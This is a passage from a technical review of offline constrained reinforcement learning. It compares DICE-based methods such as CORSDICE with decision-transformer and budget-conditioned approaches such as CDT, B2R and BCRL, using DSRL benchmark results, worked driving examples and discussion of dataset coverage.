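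Later papers often compare a new method with older ones on DSRL. These comparisons add evidence about BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE only if the researchers retrained the older methods instead of copying published scores. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (2025), for example, introduces DRCORL and reports that it consistently earned more reward than state-of-the-art methods on DSRL while meeting the safety constraints. If that result holds, the DSRL datasets contain enough information to learn safer and more rewarding policies, so the data alone doesn't explain the older methods' failures.

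## Why did DICE methods fall behind, and can they be repaired?

OptiDICE and COptiDICE fell behind other offline methods for two reasons. Their training signal becomes weak when a neural network represents $\nu$, and their weights can leave the policy untrained in some states. Researchers fixed both problems by dropping part of the gradient, which raised rewards but made the weights useless for estimating cost. CORSDICE, a constrained method from 2025, keeps this change and adds another optimisation to restore the cost estimate.

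Kim and colleagues, who designed CORSDICE, measured the gap in reward on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard collection of offline tasks. Their group includes Jongmin Lee, first author on the OptiDICE and COptiDICE papers. OptiDICE averaged 49, while SemiDICE, the same method with the changed gradient, averaged 75 and did better on eight of the nine datasets. On one hopping-robot dataset, OptiDICE scored 20 and SemiDICE scored 74.

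Both methods used a penalty strength $\alpha$ of 1 throughout, so tuning might narrow the gap. On small random problems, where a table can store $\nu$, the two performed about equally well once tuned. The weakness therefore seems to come from large, continuous problems rather than from the objective.

### Gradients that cancel

OptiDICE learns $\nu$ from the estimated advantage of each logged step, $e=r+\gamma\nu(s')-\nu(s)$. COptiDICE also subtracts $\lambda c$. Write $f_*(x)$ for the largest value of $wx-f(w)$ over all weights $w\ge0$. Each step then adds $\alpha f_*(e/\alpha)$ to the loss, and the gradient of this term is

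$$w\,\big(\gamma\nabla\nu(s')-\nabla\nu(s)\big),$$

where $w$ is the step's current weight. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ODICE*, call the part with $\nabla\nu(s)$ the forward gradient and the part with $\nabla\nu(s')$ the backward gradient. The forward gradient raises $\nu(s)$ when a logged action does well, which is how the method finds the best actions in the log. The backward gradient lowers $\nu(s')$.

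In a table, $\nu(s)$ and $\nu(s')$ are separate numbers, so one can rise while the other falls. In a neural network, consecutive states usually look alike and their values depend on mostly the same parameters, so raising $\nu(s)$ also raises $\nu(s')$. The backward gradient then undoes most of the change.

The one-state vehicle example is the extreme case, because $s$ and $s'$ are the same state. At $\gamma=0.99$, the backward gradient cancels 99% of the forward one, so training with the same step size is 100 times slower than it would be without the backward gradient. The minimum stays in the right place, because the loss also multiplies its initial-state term by $1-\gamma$.

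### What semi-gradient training drops

Semi-gradient training treats $\nu(s')$ as a fixed target and keeps only the forward gradient. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already treat their Bellman targets this way. SemiDICE trains a separate network $Q$ to predict the target, and it also replaces the initial states in the loss with states from the whole dataset:

$$\min_\nu\;\mathbb E_{d^D}\Big[\nu(s)+\alpha f_*\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-\nu(s)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],$$

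$$\min_Q\;\mathbb E_{d^D}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\nu(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

As described earlier, the network $Q$ also removes the single-sample bias. It only needs training on logged actions.

*Dual RL* (Sikchi, Zheng et al., 2023) showed that XQL (extreme Q-learning), a successful offline algorithm, is a DICE method trained in this way. XQL uses an exponential loss, which can produce very large gradients and make training diverge. The paper's variant, f-DVL, replaces the exponential with a simple polynomial. On one maze dataset, XQL scored 0, while two versions of f-DVL scored 48 and 60.

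Dropping the backward gradient has drawbacks even without a cost limit. Mao and colleagues point out that semi-gradient methods aren't guaranteed to converge in general and constrain only the policy's actions, not the states it visits. Their method, ODICE, keeps the part of the backward gradient that is perpendicular to the forward gradient. To a first approximation, this part can't undo the forward update. ODICE averaged 85 on the same nine D4RL datasets, ahead of SemiDICE.

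ODICE doesn't provide a reliable cost estimate either. Its result depends on $\eta$, which sets the strength of the backward part. Xu, Li and colleagues describe $\eta$ as hard to tune in *An Optimal Discriminator Weighted Imitation Perspective for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Kim and colleagues found that ODICE's weights in the small random problems generally matched neither a stationary distribution correction nor a policy correction.

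### States with no weight

With the chi-square divergence, every logged action in a state can get zero weight, so weighted imitation has no data to learn from in that state. Kim and colleagues show a grid world where OptiDICE leaves some states with no defined action.

This would do no harm with exact weights and a perfect policy, because a state has zero weight only if the best policy never visits it. But a neural policy makes mistakes. Suppose the vehicle's log includes a side road that the best policy avoids. If the learned policy turns onto it by accident, the network has to extrapolate from other roads, even though the log contains examples of how to drive on this one.

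SemiDICE avoids this problem because its weights can't vanish for a whole state. At the minimum of its loss, the derivative with respect to $\nu(s)$ is zero in each state. With $\mu(a|s)$ for the behaviour policy, this means

$$\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)=1\quad\text{for every logged state }s.$$

At least one logged action in each state must therefore have a positive weight.

### Why the cost estimate fails

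The same equation explains why SemiDICE can't estimate cost. It makes $\mu(a|s)\,w(s,a)$ a set of action probabilities, so $w$ is a policy correction, which doesn't account for changes in how often the policy reaches each state. SemiDICE no longer enforces the Bellman flow constraint because it drops the full gradient, which linked states through $\nu(s')$.

Kim and colleagues prove this result and trace it to the missing gradient, not the replacement of the initial states. They also show that SemiDICE approximately solves a problem that penalises only changes in action probabilities. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, its policy is proportional to $\mu(a|s)\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, the formula behind C-CRR. Semi-gradient training thus makes DICE similar to the weighted imitation methods it was meant to improve on.

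The one-state vehicle example can't show the failure, because policy and stationary corrections are equal there. Suppose instead that going fast has no immediate cost but heats the brakes. The vehicle must then go slow for one step to cool them, at a cost of 1. Slow steps still have a reward of 1 and fast steps a reward of 2, and the cost limit is still 0.3 per step. We assume $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that discounting makes no difference.

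The logged driver went fast on 25% of the steps that began with cool brakes, so 20% of all logged steps began with hot brakes. A new policy goes fast on 50% of the steps with cool brakes:

| Logged step | Share of log | Policy correction | State correction | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool brakes, slow | 60% | 0.67 | 0.83 | 33% |
| Cool brakes, fast | 20% | 2 | 0.83 | 33% |
| Hot brakes, slow | 20% | 1 | 1.67 | 33% |

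The policy corrections are right in both states. Only steps with hot brakes have a cost, and their policy correction is 1 because the vehicle has no choice there. The estimated cost is therefore $0.2\times1\times1=0.2$, which is under the limit. The true cost is 0.33, because the new policy heats the brakes more often.

The estimated cost stays at 0.2 no matter what the vehicle does when its brakes are cool, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and stays there. With the chi-square divergence, semi-gradient training at $\alpha=0.6$ produces exactly the policy in the table. At $\alpha=0.2$, the vehicle always goes fast when its brakes are cool, and its true cost is 0.5, but its estimated cost is still 0.2.

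The naive way to build a constrained SemiDICE is to subtract $\lambda c$ from the reward and update $\lambda$ from the weighted logged costs, as COptiDICE does. Kim and colleagues state that this version completely fails to satisfy the constraint. They support this with the proof and with tests of reward estimates, but they don't publish benchmark scores for it, so the size of its violations is unclear.

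### How CORSDICE recovers the missing factor

CORSDICE (Constrained Offline RL via Semi-gradient stationary DIstribution Correction Estimation) keeps SemiDICE's policy correction, now written $w(a|s)$. It then estimates the state correction $w(s)$, the share of time the new policy spends in a state divided by that state's share of the dataset. The product $w(s)\,w(a|s)$ is the stationary distribution correction needed to estimate the cost.

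The state correction has to satisfy the flow constraint:

$$w(s')\,d^D(s')=(1-\gamma)p_0(s')+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d^D}\big[w(a|s)\,w(s)\,T(s'|s,a)\big].$$

In the example, the brakes become hot only after a fast step, so $0.2\,w(\text{hot})=0.2\times2\times w(\text{cool})$. The state correction for hot brakes is therefore twice the one for cool brakes. The weighted shares must also sum to one, so the corrections are 0.83 for cool brakes and 1.67 for hot ones. The estimated cost is then $0.2\times1.67\times1=0.33$, which is correct.

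Now $\lambda$ can change, and at $\alpha=0.6$ it rises to about 0.29. The vehicle goes fast on 43% of the steps with cool brakes. The true cost is 0.3, and the reward of 1.3 is the best possible within the limit.

An offline learner doesn't know the transition probabilities $T$, so CORSDICE turns the equation into an optimisation that uses only logged samples. The flow constraints already determine $w(s)$, but the method adds a penalty $f(w(s))$ to make the problem convex. With a Lagrange multiplier $u(s)$ for each state's constraint, the problem becomes

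$$\min_u\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E\big[u(s_0)\big]+\mathbb E_{s\sim d^D}\Big[f_*\Big(\mathbb E_{a,s'}\big[w(a|s)\,(\gamma u(s')-u(s))\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This has the same form as OptiDICE's loss, but without a reward, because the policy is already fixed.

The inner average is over all logged actions in a state and all the states that follow them, but a typical log has only one action and one next state for each state. Using each logged step on its own would bias the result. In the brake example with the chi-square divergence, the estimated cost would be 0.28, again under the limit, and the weights would describe a policy that goes fast on 39% of the steps with cool brakes instead of 50%.

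CORSDICE reduces this bias with an auxiliary network $A(s)$, trained to predict the inner average:

$$\min_A\;\mathbb E_{d^D}\Big[\big(A(s)-w(a|s)(\gamma u(s')-u(s))\big)^2\Big].$$

The state correction is then $w(s)=\max(0,(f')^{-1}(A(s)))$. The update of $u$ uses this value instead of the single-sample value. Kim and colleagues prove that $u$ keeps the same optimum when $A$ is exact, but acknowledge that errors in $A$ can leave some bias.

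Finally, CORSDICE raises $\lambda$ when

$$\mathbb E_{d^D}\big[w(s)\,w(a|s)\,c(s,a)\big]$$

exceeds the per-step limit, and lowers it otherwise. The policy network imitates the log with the weights $w(a|s)$ alone, so it still learns in states where $w(s)$ is zero.

The repair also has weaknesses. Each training step updates six quantities: $\nu$, $Q$, $A$, $u$, $\lambda$ and the policy. The evaluation problem needs the full gradient through $u(s)$ and $u(s')$ to enforce the flow constraint, so the cancellation that slowed OptiDICE could also slow the cost estimate. Like plain COptiDICE, CORSDICE also constrains the ordinary cost estimate without a margin for estimation error.

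### An independent derivation with a different aim

Xu and colleagues published the same central result at ICLR 2025: semi-gradient training learns a ratio of action probabilities, and solving the flow constraint recovers the missing state ratio. Kim and colleagues say they had derived their version independently for a paper submitted to another conference in 2024. Two separate derivations make a mathematical error less likely, but the work by Xu and colleagues has no cost limit, so it doesn't test whether CORSDICE is safe.

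The two groups also disagree about whether states with zero weight are useful. Xu and colleagues think they are, because a policy correction makes the network imitate actions even in bad states that a good policy would never reach. This can worsen the policy's behaviour in good states when similar states share parameters. Their method, IDRL (iterative dual reinforcement learning), deletes the logged steps with zero weight and retrains on the rest.

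Their experiments give some support to each view. On nine robot datasets, IDRL averaged 91, but only 57 when it filtered the data with policy corrections. That filter can delete steps from the middle of a trajectory, which leaves the preceding steps without a reliable target. However, a single round of IDRL with the full correction averaged only 73, while SQL (sparse Q-learning), which weights actions much as SemiDICE does, averaged 83.

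The methods may have been tuned differently, but these scores suggest that most of IDRL's gain came from repeated filtering. They don't show that multiplying the imitation weights once by $w(s)$ improves a policy, so it is reasonable to use $w(s)$ only for the cost estimate, as CORSDICE does.

### Tests of the recovered estimate

Kim and colleagues tested the estimates by training SemiDICE policies on data from three simulated robots and predicting their discounted returns. They compared four estimators. DualDICE, by Nachum and colleagues, estimates the correction for a given policy. IHOPE, an older method, also starts from a policy correction but finds the state correction by training two opposing objectives against each other. The table gives the typical size of the error, as a root mean square:

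| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy correction alone | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| Policy and recovered state corrections | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

Adding the state correction reduced the error by 70% to 92%. The corrected estimate also beat DualDICE and IHOPE on every robot. DualDICE was at some disadvantage because it needs an explicit policy, so its estimate also depends on how well a network has imitated the weights. All of these errors are in estimates of reward. The same weights apply to cost, but a rare cost could be harder to estimate than the steady reward of a running robot.

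### Scores on DSRL

On the 38 DSRL tasks, Kim and colleagues report that CORSDICE met the average limit on every one. The suite columns give the average normalised cost, with the normalised reward in brackets:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of safe trajectories only | 0.68 (0.35) | 0.84 (0.49) | 0.18 (0.45) | 30 of 38 |
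| BCQ-Lag | 3.15 (0.56) | 1.78 (0.75) | 2.43 (1.33) | 6 of 38 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.94 (0.47) | 1.56 (0.02) | 0.14 (0.01) | 19 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 1.78 (0.48) | 1.47 (0.59) | 1.58 (0.73) | 12 of 38 |
| CORSDICE | 0.71 (0.40) | 0.77 (0.54) | 0.85 (0.62) | 38 of 38 |

CORSDICE achieved this without giving up reward, unlike BEAR-Lag on MetaDrive. Of the 30 tasks where imitating safe trajectories met the limit, CORSDICE earned more reward than imitation on 25, the same on two and less on three. Its costs also fell as the limit became stricter, as they should for a constrained method, while the costs of other methods sometimes rose.

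The perfect record depends partly on how the researchers chose which results to report. They tried several values of $\alpha$, measured each policy's cost in the simulator and reported the highest reward among the safe policies. If half of all settings were safe on a task, five settings chosen at random would include a safe one 97% of the time. The score of 38 therefore shows that a safe setting existed for each task, but a user without a simulator might not have found it.

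This selection can't explain the whole gap between methods, because the researchers gave every baseline the same tuning budget and COptiDICE still failed on 26 tasks. But their formulas for COptiDICE leave out its upper bound on cost, so they may have run the plain version, which also exceeded its cost limits in its designers' tests.

The baseline scores also differ from those in the original benchmark. Kim and colleagues trained each method for a million steps, ten times as many as the benchmark did, and used different tuning. On HalfCheetahVelocity, they reported a normalised cost of 1.16 for BCQ-Lag, compared with 18.21 in the benchmark. On the MetaDrive task easydense, BCQ-Lag was safe and COptiDICE unsafe in the benchmark, but Kim and colleagues found a higher cost for BCQ-Lag (1.99) than for COptiDICE (1.13). Rankings of these older methods on single tasks are therefore not very reliable.

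Converting the cost limit is another source of error. CORSDICE trains on discounted costs, but the benchmark uses undiscounted totals. Kim and colleagues convert the limit by assuming that cost is spread evenly over an episode, so a limit of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes about 0.02 per step. They report that DSRL uses the same adjustment.

In the earlier town example, where only the first 50 of 1,000 steps are dangerous, this assumption would make a policy that exactly meets its episode limit appear to incur almost eight times the allowed cost. If the danger came late in the episode, the policy's cost would appear too low, and the policy could violate the limit even if its discounted cost were estimated exactly.

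The D-CORSDICE version replaces the simple policy network with a diffusion model, which generates actions by removing noise in many small steps and can represent several distinct choices. Kim and colleagues tested it on 26 tasks with stricter limits of 5 or 10 per episode. Both D-CORSDICE and FISOR, another diffusion-based method, met the limit on every task. The FISOR scores came from the FISOR paper. D-CORSDICE earned more reward than FISOR on average in Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.47 against 0.39) and MetaDrive (0.43 against 0.36), and about the same in Safety-Gymnasium.

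## How do newer methods avoid the same failures?

CORSDICE keeps the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ but corrects the cost estimate used to update it. Several other recent methods drop the multiplier. Some train a policy to match a cost target set by the user, some change the dataset before training, and others determine which actions fit within the remaining cost budget. On DSRL, the best of these methods exceed the cost limit far less often than BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE, but they still depend on the logged data for information about how costly an action is.

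### Requesting a cost instead of pricing it

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the problem into one of prediction. Their constrained decision transformer (CDT) is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It reads the last few steps of an episode and predicts the next action. At each step it also receives the reward and the cost still to come in that episode:

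$$R_t=\sum_{k\ge t}r_k,\qquad C_t=\sum_{k\ge t}c_k.$$

During training, these totals come from the log, which shows how each episode ended. When the policy runs, the user chooses the starting totals. If the user requests a reward of 80 and a cost of 10, the policy should take actions like those that preceded such totals in the log. After each step, the program subtracts that step's reward and cost from the requested totals.

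The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) learns only by imitating the logged actions. It has no critic, so errors can't build up through Bellman backups, and no multiplier that a biased cost estimate could push too low. The user can also change the cost limit without retraining, whereas BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE train for one limit at a time.

The requested reward and cost can conflict. Suppose an episode of the vehicle example lasts ten steps, so its cost limit is 3. A reward of 20 would require going fast on every step, at an average cost of 10. If the user asks for both a reward of 20 and a cost of 3, CDT might follow either request.

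Liu and colleagues handle this by adding relabelled trajectories to the dataset. They pick a cost at random, then a reward higher than any logged trajectory achieved at that cost. They copy the highest-reward trajectory whose cost is no higher than the chosen one, and shift its labels to match the chosen cost and reward. The network learns from these copies that when the requested reward is impossible at the requested cost, it should produce the best behaviour that stays within that cost.

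CDT also outputs a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, with a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. Liu and colleagues argue that a policy that gives only one action for each situation is more likely to make systematic errors that take it outside the data.

They tested CDT on five running and circling tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym, with a limit of 10 per episode and the same settings on every task. Rewards here run from 0 to 100:

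| Method | Average normalised cost | Average reward | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.72 | 83.0 | 5 of 5 |
| CDT without relabelled trajectories | 1.54 | 85.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision transformer with a cost input only | 4.42 | 86.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.39 | 71.0 | 5 of 5 |
| BCQ-Lag | 2.67 | 79.5 | 0 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 2.96 | 50.7 | 2 of 5 |

With only a cost input added, an ordinary decision transformer eventually exceeded the cost limit as the requested reward increased. When it was also trained on the relabelled trajectories, both reward and cost levelled off.

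These five tasks were favourable to CDT. In the full DSRL benchmark, it also met the average limit on all five, but on only 21 of the 38 tasks overall. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly chosen request can harm performance, that CDT has no rigorous safety guarantee, and that it needs to observe each reward and cost as soon as it occurs.

That last requirement can also produce a negative request. If the vehicle incurs a cost of 4 in its first few steps, the remaining request becomes −1. Costs are never negative, so no trajectory in the log has that label, and the network has to extrapolate just when the policy has exceeded its limit.

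### Treating the limit as a boundary

CDT learns from each logged trajectory how to behave when the requested cost equals that trajectory's cost. If a dataset's costs are spread evenly from 0 to 200, only 1% of trajectories have a cost between 19 and 21. When a user requests a cost of 20, CDT's behaviour depends on that 1% and on how well the network generalises from the rest.

*Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) criticizes CDT for treating reward and cost in the same way. A requested reward is a target, but a cost limit is an upper bound, so a trajectory with a cost of 5 is also a good example of how to stay under a limit of 20.

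Their method, B2R, discards every trajectory whose total cost $C(\tau)$ exceeds the limit $\hat c$. It then adds the same amount to all the cost labels in each remaining trajectory:

$$C'_t=C_t+\big(\hat c-C(\tau)\big).$$

With a limit of 20, a trajectory with a total cost of 5 now starts with a label of 20 and ends with 15. Every safe trajectory becomes an example of how to act with a budget of 20. In the evenly spread dataset, this relabeling raises the share of directly relevant trajectories from 1% to 10%.

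Su and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simplified driving task that rewards speed but adds a cost above a speed of 10. A policy trained only on trajectories at exactly 10 kept overcorrecting and exceeding the limit. B2R also learned from slower trajectories and stayed below the limit.

In tests on nine DSRL tasks, removing the shifted labels from B2R raised costs on nearly all of them and left reward unchanged. Costs also rose when the unsafe trajectories stayed in the data. B2R uses rotary position embeddings, which encode the distance between steps. On some tasks, replacing them with absolute positions raised costs and lowered reward.

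Su and colleagues prove that B2R meets the cost limit if its implicit cost predictions are accurate enough. This assumption is demanding because the planned cost must be below the limit by more than the sum of the prediction errors over the episode. An average error of 0.01 per step adds up to 10 over 1,000 steps, which is half of a limit of 20.

B2R is also less flexible than CDT because its filter and labels depend on one chosen limit. Su and colleagues describe an early version that handles several limits.

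### Removing the temptation from the data

B2R changes the data before training a policy, and this can help ordinary algorithms too. Liu and colleagues removed trajectories from the datasets for two tasks if they exceeded the cost limit and earned more reward than trajectories at the limit. They then trained plain BCQ, which ignores cost, on the remaining data. Its average normalised cost fell from 4.2 to 0.85, and its reward fell from 79 to 62. On one of the two tasks, its cost was still slightly over the limit, at 1.19.

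The reduced datasets could still contain unsafe trajectories, but these no longer earned the most reward, so a learner that only maximises reward is less likely to copy them. In DSRL's "tempting" datasets, by contrast, unsafe trajectories do earn the most reward.

Su and colleagues describe two methods from 2024 that take the idea further. One of them, TraC, sorts trajectories into desirable and undesirable sets, so that the policy learns from the desirable ones and avoids the undesirable ones. On DSRL's MetaDrive driving tasks, TraC was very cautious, with a normalised cost of 0.05 and about half of B2R's reward. On some Safety-Gymnasium tasks, it far exceeded the cost limit, with a normalised cost of 3.21 for a swimming robot.

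OASIS reshapes the dataset with a diffusion model that can generate new low-cost, high-reward samples. This could help when good safe trajectories are rare, but the policy depends on whether the generated behaviour would really be safe.

### Lucky episodes

CDT, B2R and filters of this kind judge a trajectory by the cost it actually incurred, so when costs are random, some trajectories look safe only by chance.

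In the vehicle example, about 74% of the logged driver's ten-step episodes have a total cost within the limit of 3. The recorded cost in these episodes averages 0.105 per step. But the driver went fast on 15.8% of the steps, so a policy that copied these episodes would have a true cost of 0.158 per step.

That policy is still safe, but requesting a high reward makes the problem worse. Among 1,000 such episodes, about five would have five fast steps and a total cost of no more than 2. These episodes make a reward of 15 appear possible within the limit. If a user requests that reward, CDT or B2R would learn to go fast on half the steps, at an average cost of 5.

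CDT's relabelling can spread the error because it copies the best trajectory under each cost. Liu and colleagues therefore filter out trajectories with unusual combinations of reward and cost, and copy trajectories sampled from near the best one instead of always copying the best. This works when lucky trajectories are rare, but is less suited to tasks where the starting position is random and luck is common.

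A log can also contain no violations, in which case filtering removes nothing and every cost label is zero. Information about costs then has to come from outside the log, such as from a model of the environment.

### Avoiding every violation is a different problem

Another group of methods checks whether the agent can still stay safe from its current state. A car travelling too fast towards a wall hasn't violated a safety constraint yet, but it may already be too late to brake.

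FISOR, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, is the best-known offline example. As Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) explain in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, it starts from a function $h(s)$ that is zero or negative in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. It then learns

$$V_h^*(s)=\min_\pi\max_t h(s_t),$$

which is the worst value of $h$ on the way forward under the safest possible policy. If $V_h^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can avoid violations from state $s$ onwards. The states that pass this test form the largest set in which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. FISOR's policy is a diffusion model that uses this set as a guide.

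FISOR's objective differs from an expected-cost limit because it takes the maximum violation over time, so even one violation breaks the constraint. In the vehicle example, a zero-violation policy must always go slow, while the best policy under the cost limit goes fast on some steps.

The two policies have different tasks, so ranking them by reward would favour the one with the looser requirement, and ranking them by cost would favour the one with the stricter requirement. FISOR's scores therefore can't show whether it uses a cost budget better or worse than BCQ-Lag or COptiDICE. The strict cost limits in the comparison with D-CORSDICE reduce this problem but don't remove it, because FISOR still aims for zero cost.

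Latent feasibility guidance, the 2026 method that also limits the policy's distance from the behaviour policy, keeps an expected-cost limit.

### Checking what the remaining budget can cover

Brahmanage and Kumar's BCRL (budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning) adapts the idea of a safe set to an expected-cost limit. It gives the policy a remaining budget $\delta$ as an extra input. The policy may take an action only if the lowest expected cost that could follow it does not exceed this budget.

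BCRL first trains two cost critics and ignores reward. $Q_C^*(s,a)$ is the lowest expected discounted cost after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $V_C^*(s)$ is the lowest from state $s$. The main version uses IQL (implicit Q-learning), which estimates these values from logged actions alone. It fits $V_C^*$ to a weighted average of the logged actions' costs that gives more weight to the lower ones. An action $a$ is allowed when

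$$Q_C^*(s,a)\le\delta.$$

These critics don't depend on the policy that BCRL later trains to earn reward. So, unlike in BCQ-Lag, a poor policy can't distort the cost estimates, and there is no $\lambda$ to tune.

The budget has to change as the vehicle drives. The obvious rule subtracts each cost and divides by the discount factor:

$$\delta'=\frac{\delta-c}{\gamma}.$$

This works when nothing is random. But suppose the vehicle has a budget of 1, which is just enough for a fast step with an average cost of 1. If the step turns out to cost 2, the budget becomes negative and no action is allowed, not even going slow.

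For random environments, Brahmanage and Kumar use a different update:

$$\delta'=V_C^*(s')+\frac{\delta-Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the lowest expected cost from the state the vehicle has reached. The second is the slack, the part of the budget left unused by the chosen action. Because an allowed action never leaves negative slack, the new budget always covers at least one action. The budget rises if the expected cost from the new state is higher than predicted and falls if it is lower.

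These changes cancel out on average. Writing $c$ for the average cost of the chosen action, the Bellman equation gives

$$c+\gamma\,\mathbb E[\delta']=\delta.$$

At each step, the expected cost plus the discounted expected next budget therefore equals the current budget. The budget never becomes negative, so total expected cost can't exceed the starting budget. Brahmanage and Kumar prove this for any policy that takes only allowed actions, provided the critics are exact and the limit is achievable.

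To train the policy, BCRL attaches random budgets to each logged step, all large enough to cover the logged action. Every step stays in the dataset, including those from unsafe trajectories. An ordinary offline algorithm then maximises reward, finishing with weighted imitation much like CRR's. The budget is part of the state, so one trained policy can serve many cost limits.

### The vehicle with a budget

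In the vehicle example, the lowest possible cost is always zero, because the vehicle can go slow forever. A fast step therefore needs a budget of 1, and the starting budget is 30. A slow first step raises the budget to 30.3, and a fast first step lowers it to 29.3.

A simple rule is to go fast whenever the budget is above 30 and slow otherwise. The vehicle then goes fast on 30% of steps, which is optimal. The rule needs neither randomisation nor a precise value of $\lambda$, which were what made the example difficult for BCQ-Lag.

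However, BCRL does not favor this rule, because any order of fast and slow steps that eventually uses the whole budget earns the same discounted reward. The vehicle could drive like the logged driver for 207 steps while its budget grows from 30 to 100, and then drive fast from then on. Its discounted cost would still be 30, but its total cost over a 1,000-step episode would be about 834 instead of 300, so a benchmark that counts undiscounted costs would record a serious violation.

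Errors in the cost critic still matter. The update for random environments uses only the critics' predictions, never the cost that actually occurred. If the critic puts the cost of a fast step at 0.8 instead of 1, the budget runs down too slowly, and the discounted cost can reach 37.5. The simpler update would use the true cost, but it can leave the agent with no allowed actions.

The trained policy may not follow the rule exactly either. BCRL relies on the policy staying close to training data that contains only allowed actions, and it doesn't block forbidden actions when the policy runs. Brahmanage and Kumar report that they needed no extra penalty, but their proof doesn't cover a network that sometimes picks a forbidden action.

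The set of allowed actions can also be too strict in random environments, because it excludes some policies that meet the limit on average but take an action that exceeds the budget. In a grid world with a known best policy, BCRL met the cost limit and earned only slightly less reward than that policy because of this strictness. The gap closed as the randomness decreased.

### Scores on the same benchmark

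The DSRL protocol allows a more direct comparison. The suite columns show the average normalised cost, with the normalised reward in brackets:

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) | 8 of 38 |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) | 8 of 38 |
| Imitation of safe trajectories | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) | 31 of 38 |
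| CDT | 1.06 (0.54) | 1.04 (0.68) | 0.80 (0.42) | 21 of 38 |
| B2R | 0.73 (0.42) | 0.50 (0.62) | 0.62 (0.72) | 35 of 38 |
| BCRL | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.67 (0.58) | 0.81 (0.69) | 38 of 38 |

Su and colleagues report exactly the same averages for BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE as DSRL, so their comparison adds no new evidence about those two methods. Both methods also broke the limit on most tasks when Kim and colleagues retrained them, so the gap to B2R and BCRL is large whichever results are used.

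Imitating safe trajectories is a harder baseline to beat. CDT earned more reward than this simple method but met the limit on ten fewer tasks. B2R met the limit on four more tasks than imitation did and earned more reward in all three simulators. Its lead in reward looks largest on MetaDrive, where it scored 0.72 against 0.18 for imitation, but Kim and colleagues got 0.45 there with the same kind of imitation.

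B2R failed on three circle tasks. Su and colleagues blame the datasets, which they say contain too few examples of precise control near the edge of the safe zone. BCRL's results make this less convincing:

| Task | B2R: cost (reward) | BCRL: cost (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| CarCircle1 | 2.14 (0.51) | 0.48 (0.50) |
| CarCircle2 | 1.90 (0.42) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| AntCircle | 1.36 (0.45) | 0.79 (0.56) |

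BCRL met the limit on all three and earned about as much reward or more, so the benchmark's datasets evidently contain enough information to learn a safe policy. BCRL may have done better because it can combine safe parts of trajectories that B2R discards for having too high a total cost.

BCRL's perfect count should be treated with some caution. Its normalised cost was between 0.90 and 0.99 on seven tasks, and each score is an average over three limits, so the policy may have exceeded one of them. Results also varied widely between runs on some tasks. In PointButton1, where a robot has to reach a marked button, the cost was 0.79 with a standard deviation of 2.10.

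Brahmanage and Kumar use the update for random environments in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, and the simpler update in MetaDrive. The simpler update also met the limit on all 29 tasks in the first two simulators, though it earned slightly less reward, so the choice of update doesn't explain the safety record there.

### A test with recorded ship traffic

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained BCRL on about two years of vessel movements in the Singapore Strait. The learned policy steers one ship towards its goal. It incurs a cost when it comes within 555 metres of another vessel, which counts as a close encounter. The tests used the most congested fifth of the scenarios:

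| Policy | Close-encounter rate | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded captains | 30% | 100% |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% |

CAPS and CCAC are other methods that can adapt to different cost limits. CCAC had the fewest close encounters, but it never reached the goal and sailed at an unrealistic average speed of 21 metres per second, compared with 4.4 for the captains.

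BCRL's improvement over the captains is small, with a standard deviation of three percentage points across its results. BCRL also failed to reach the goal in 12% of cases. The surrounding ships replay their recorded routes, so they can't react to the ship that BCRL controls. In real traffic, another captain might turn to avoid that ship, or turn into its path.

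## Can a fixed dataset guarantee that a policy is safe?

A fixed dataset can support a safety guarantee only if it contains enough samples of the states the policy will reach and the actions it will take. Researchers obtained the benchmark scores above by running the finished policies in a simulator, so those scores are not guarantees based on the dataset. Theorems about offline learning use only the dataset, but they assume it has adequate coverage, which researchers often can't confirm from the data.

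### Coverage and concentrability

The usual measure of coverage is the *concentrability coefficient*. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define it as the largest ratio of a policy's stationary distribution to the dataset's distribution:

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}.$$

This is the largest value of the correction $w$ that COptiDICE uses as a weight. It is $0.3/0.2=1.5$ for a vehicle that goes fast 30% of the time, 5 for one that always goes fast, and infinite for any policy that sometimes uses the very fast setting, which the logged driver never used.

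Two possible worlds show why no method can certify the cost of that setting from the log:

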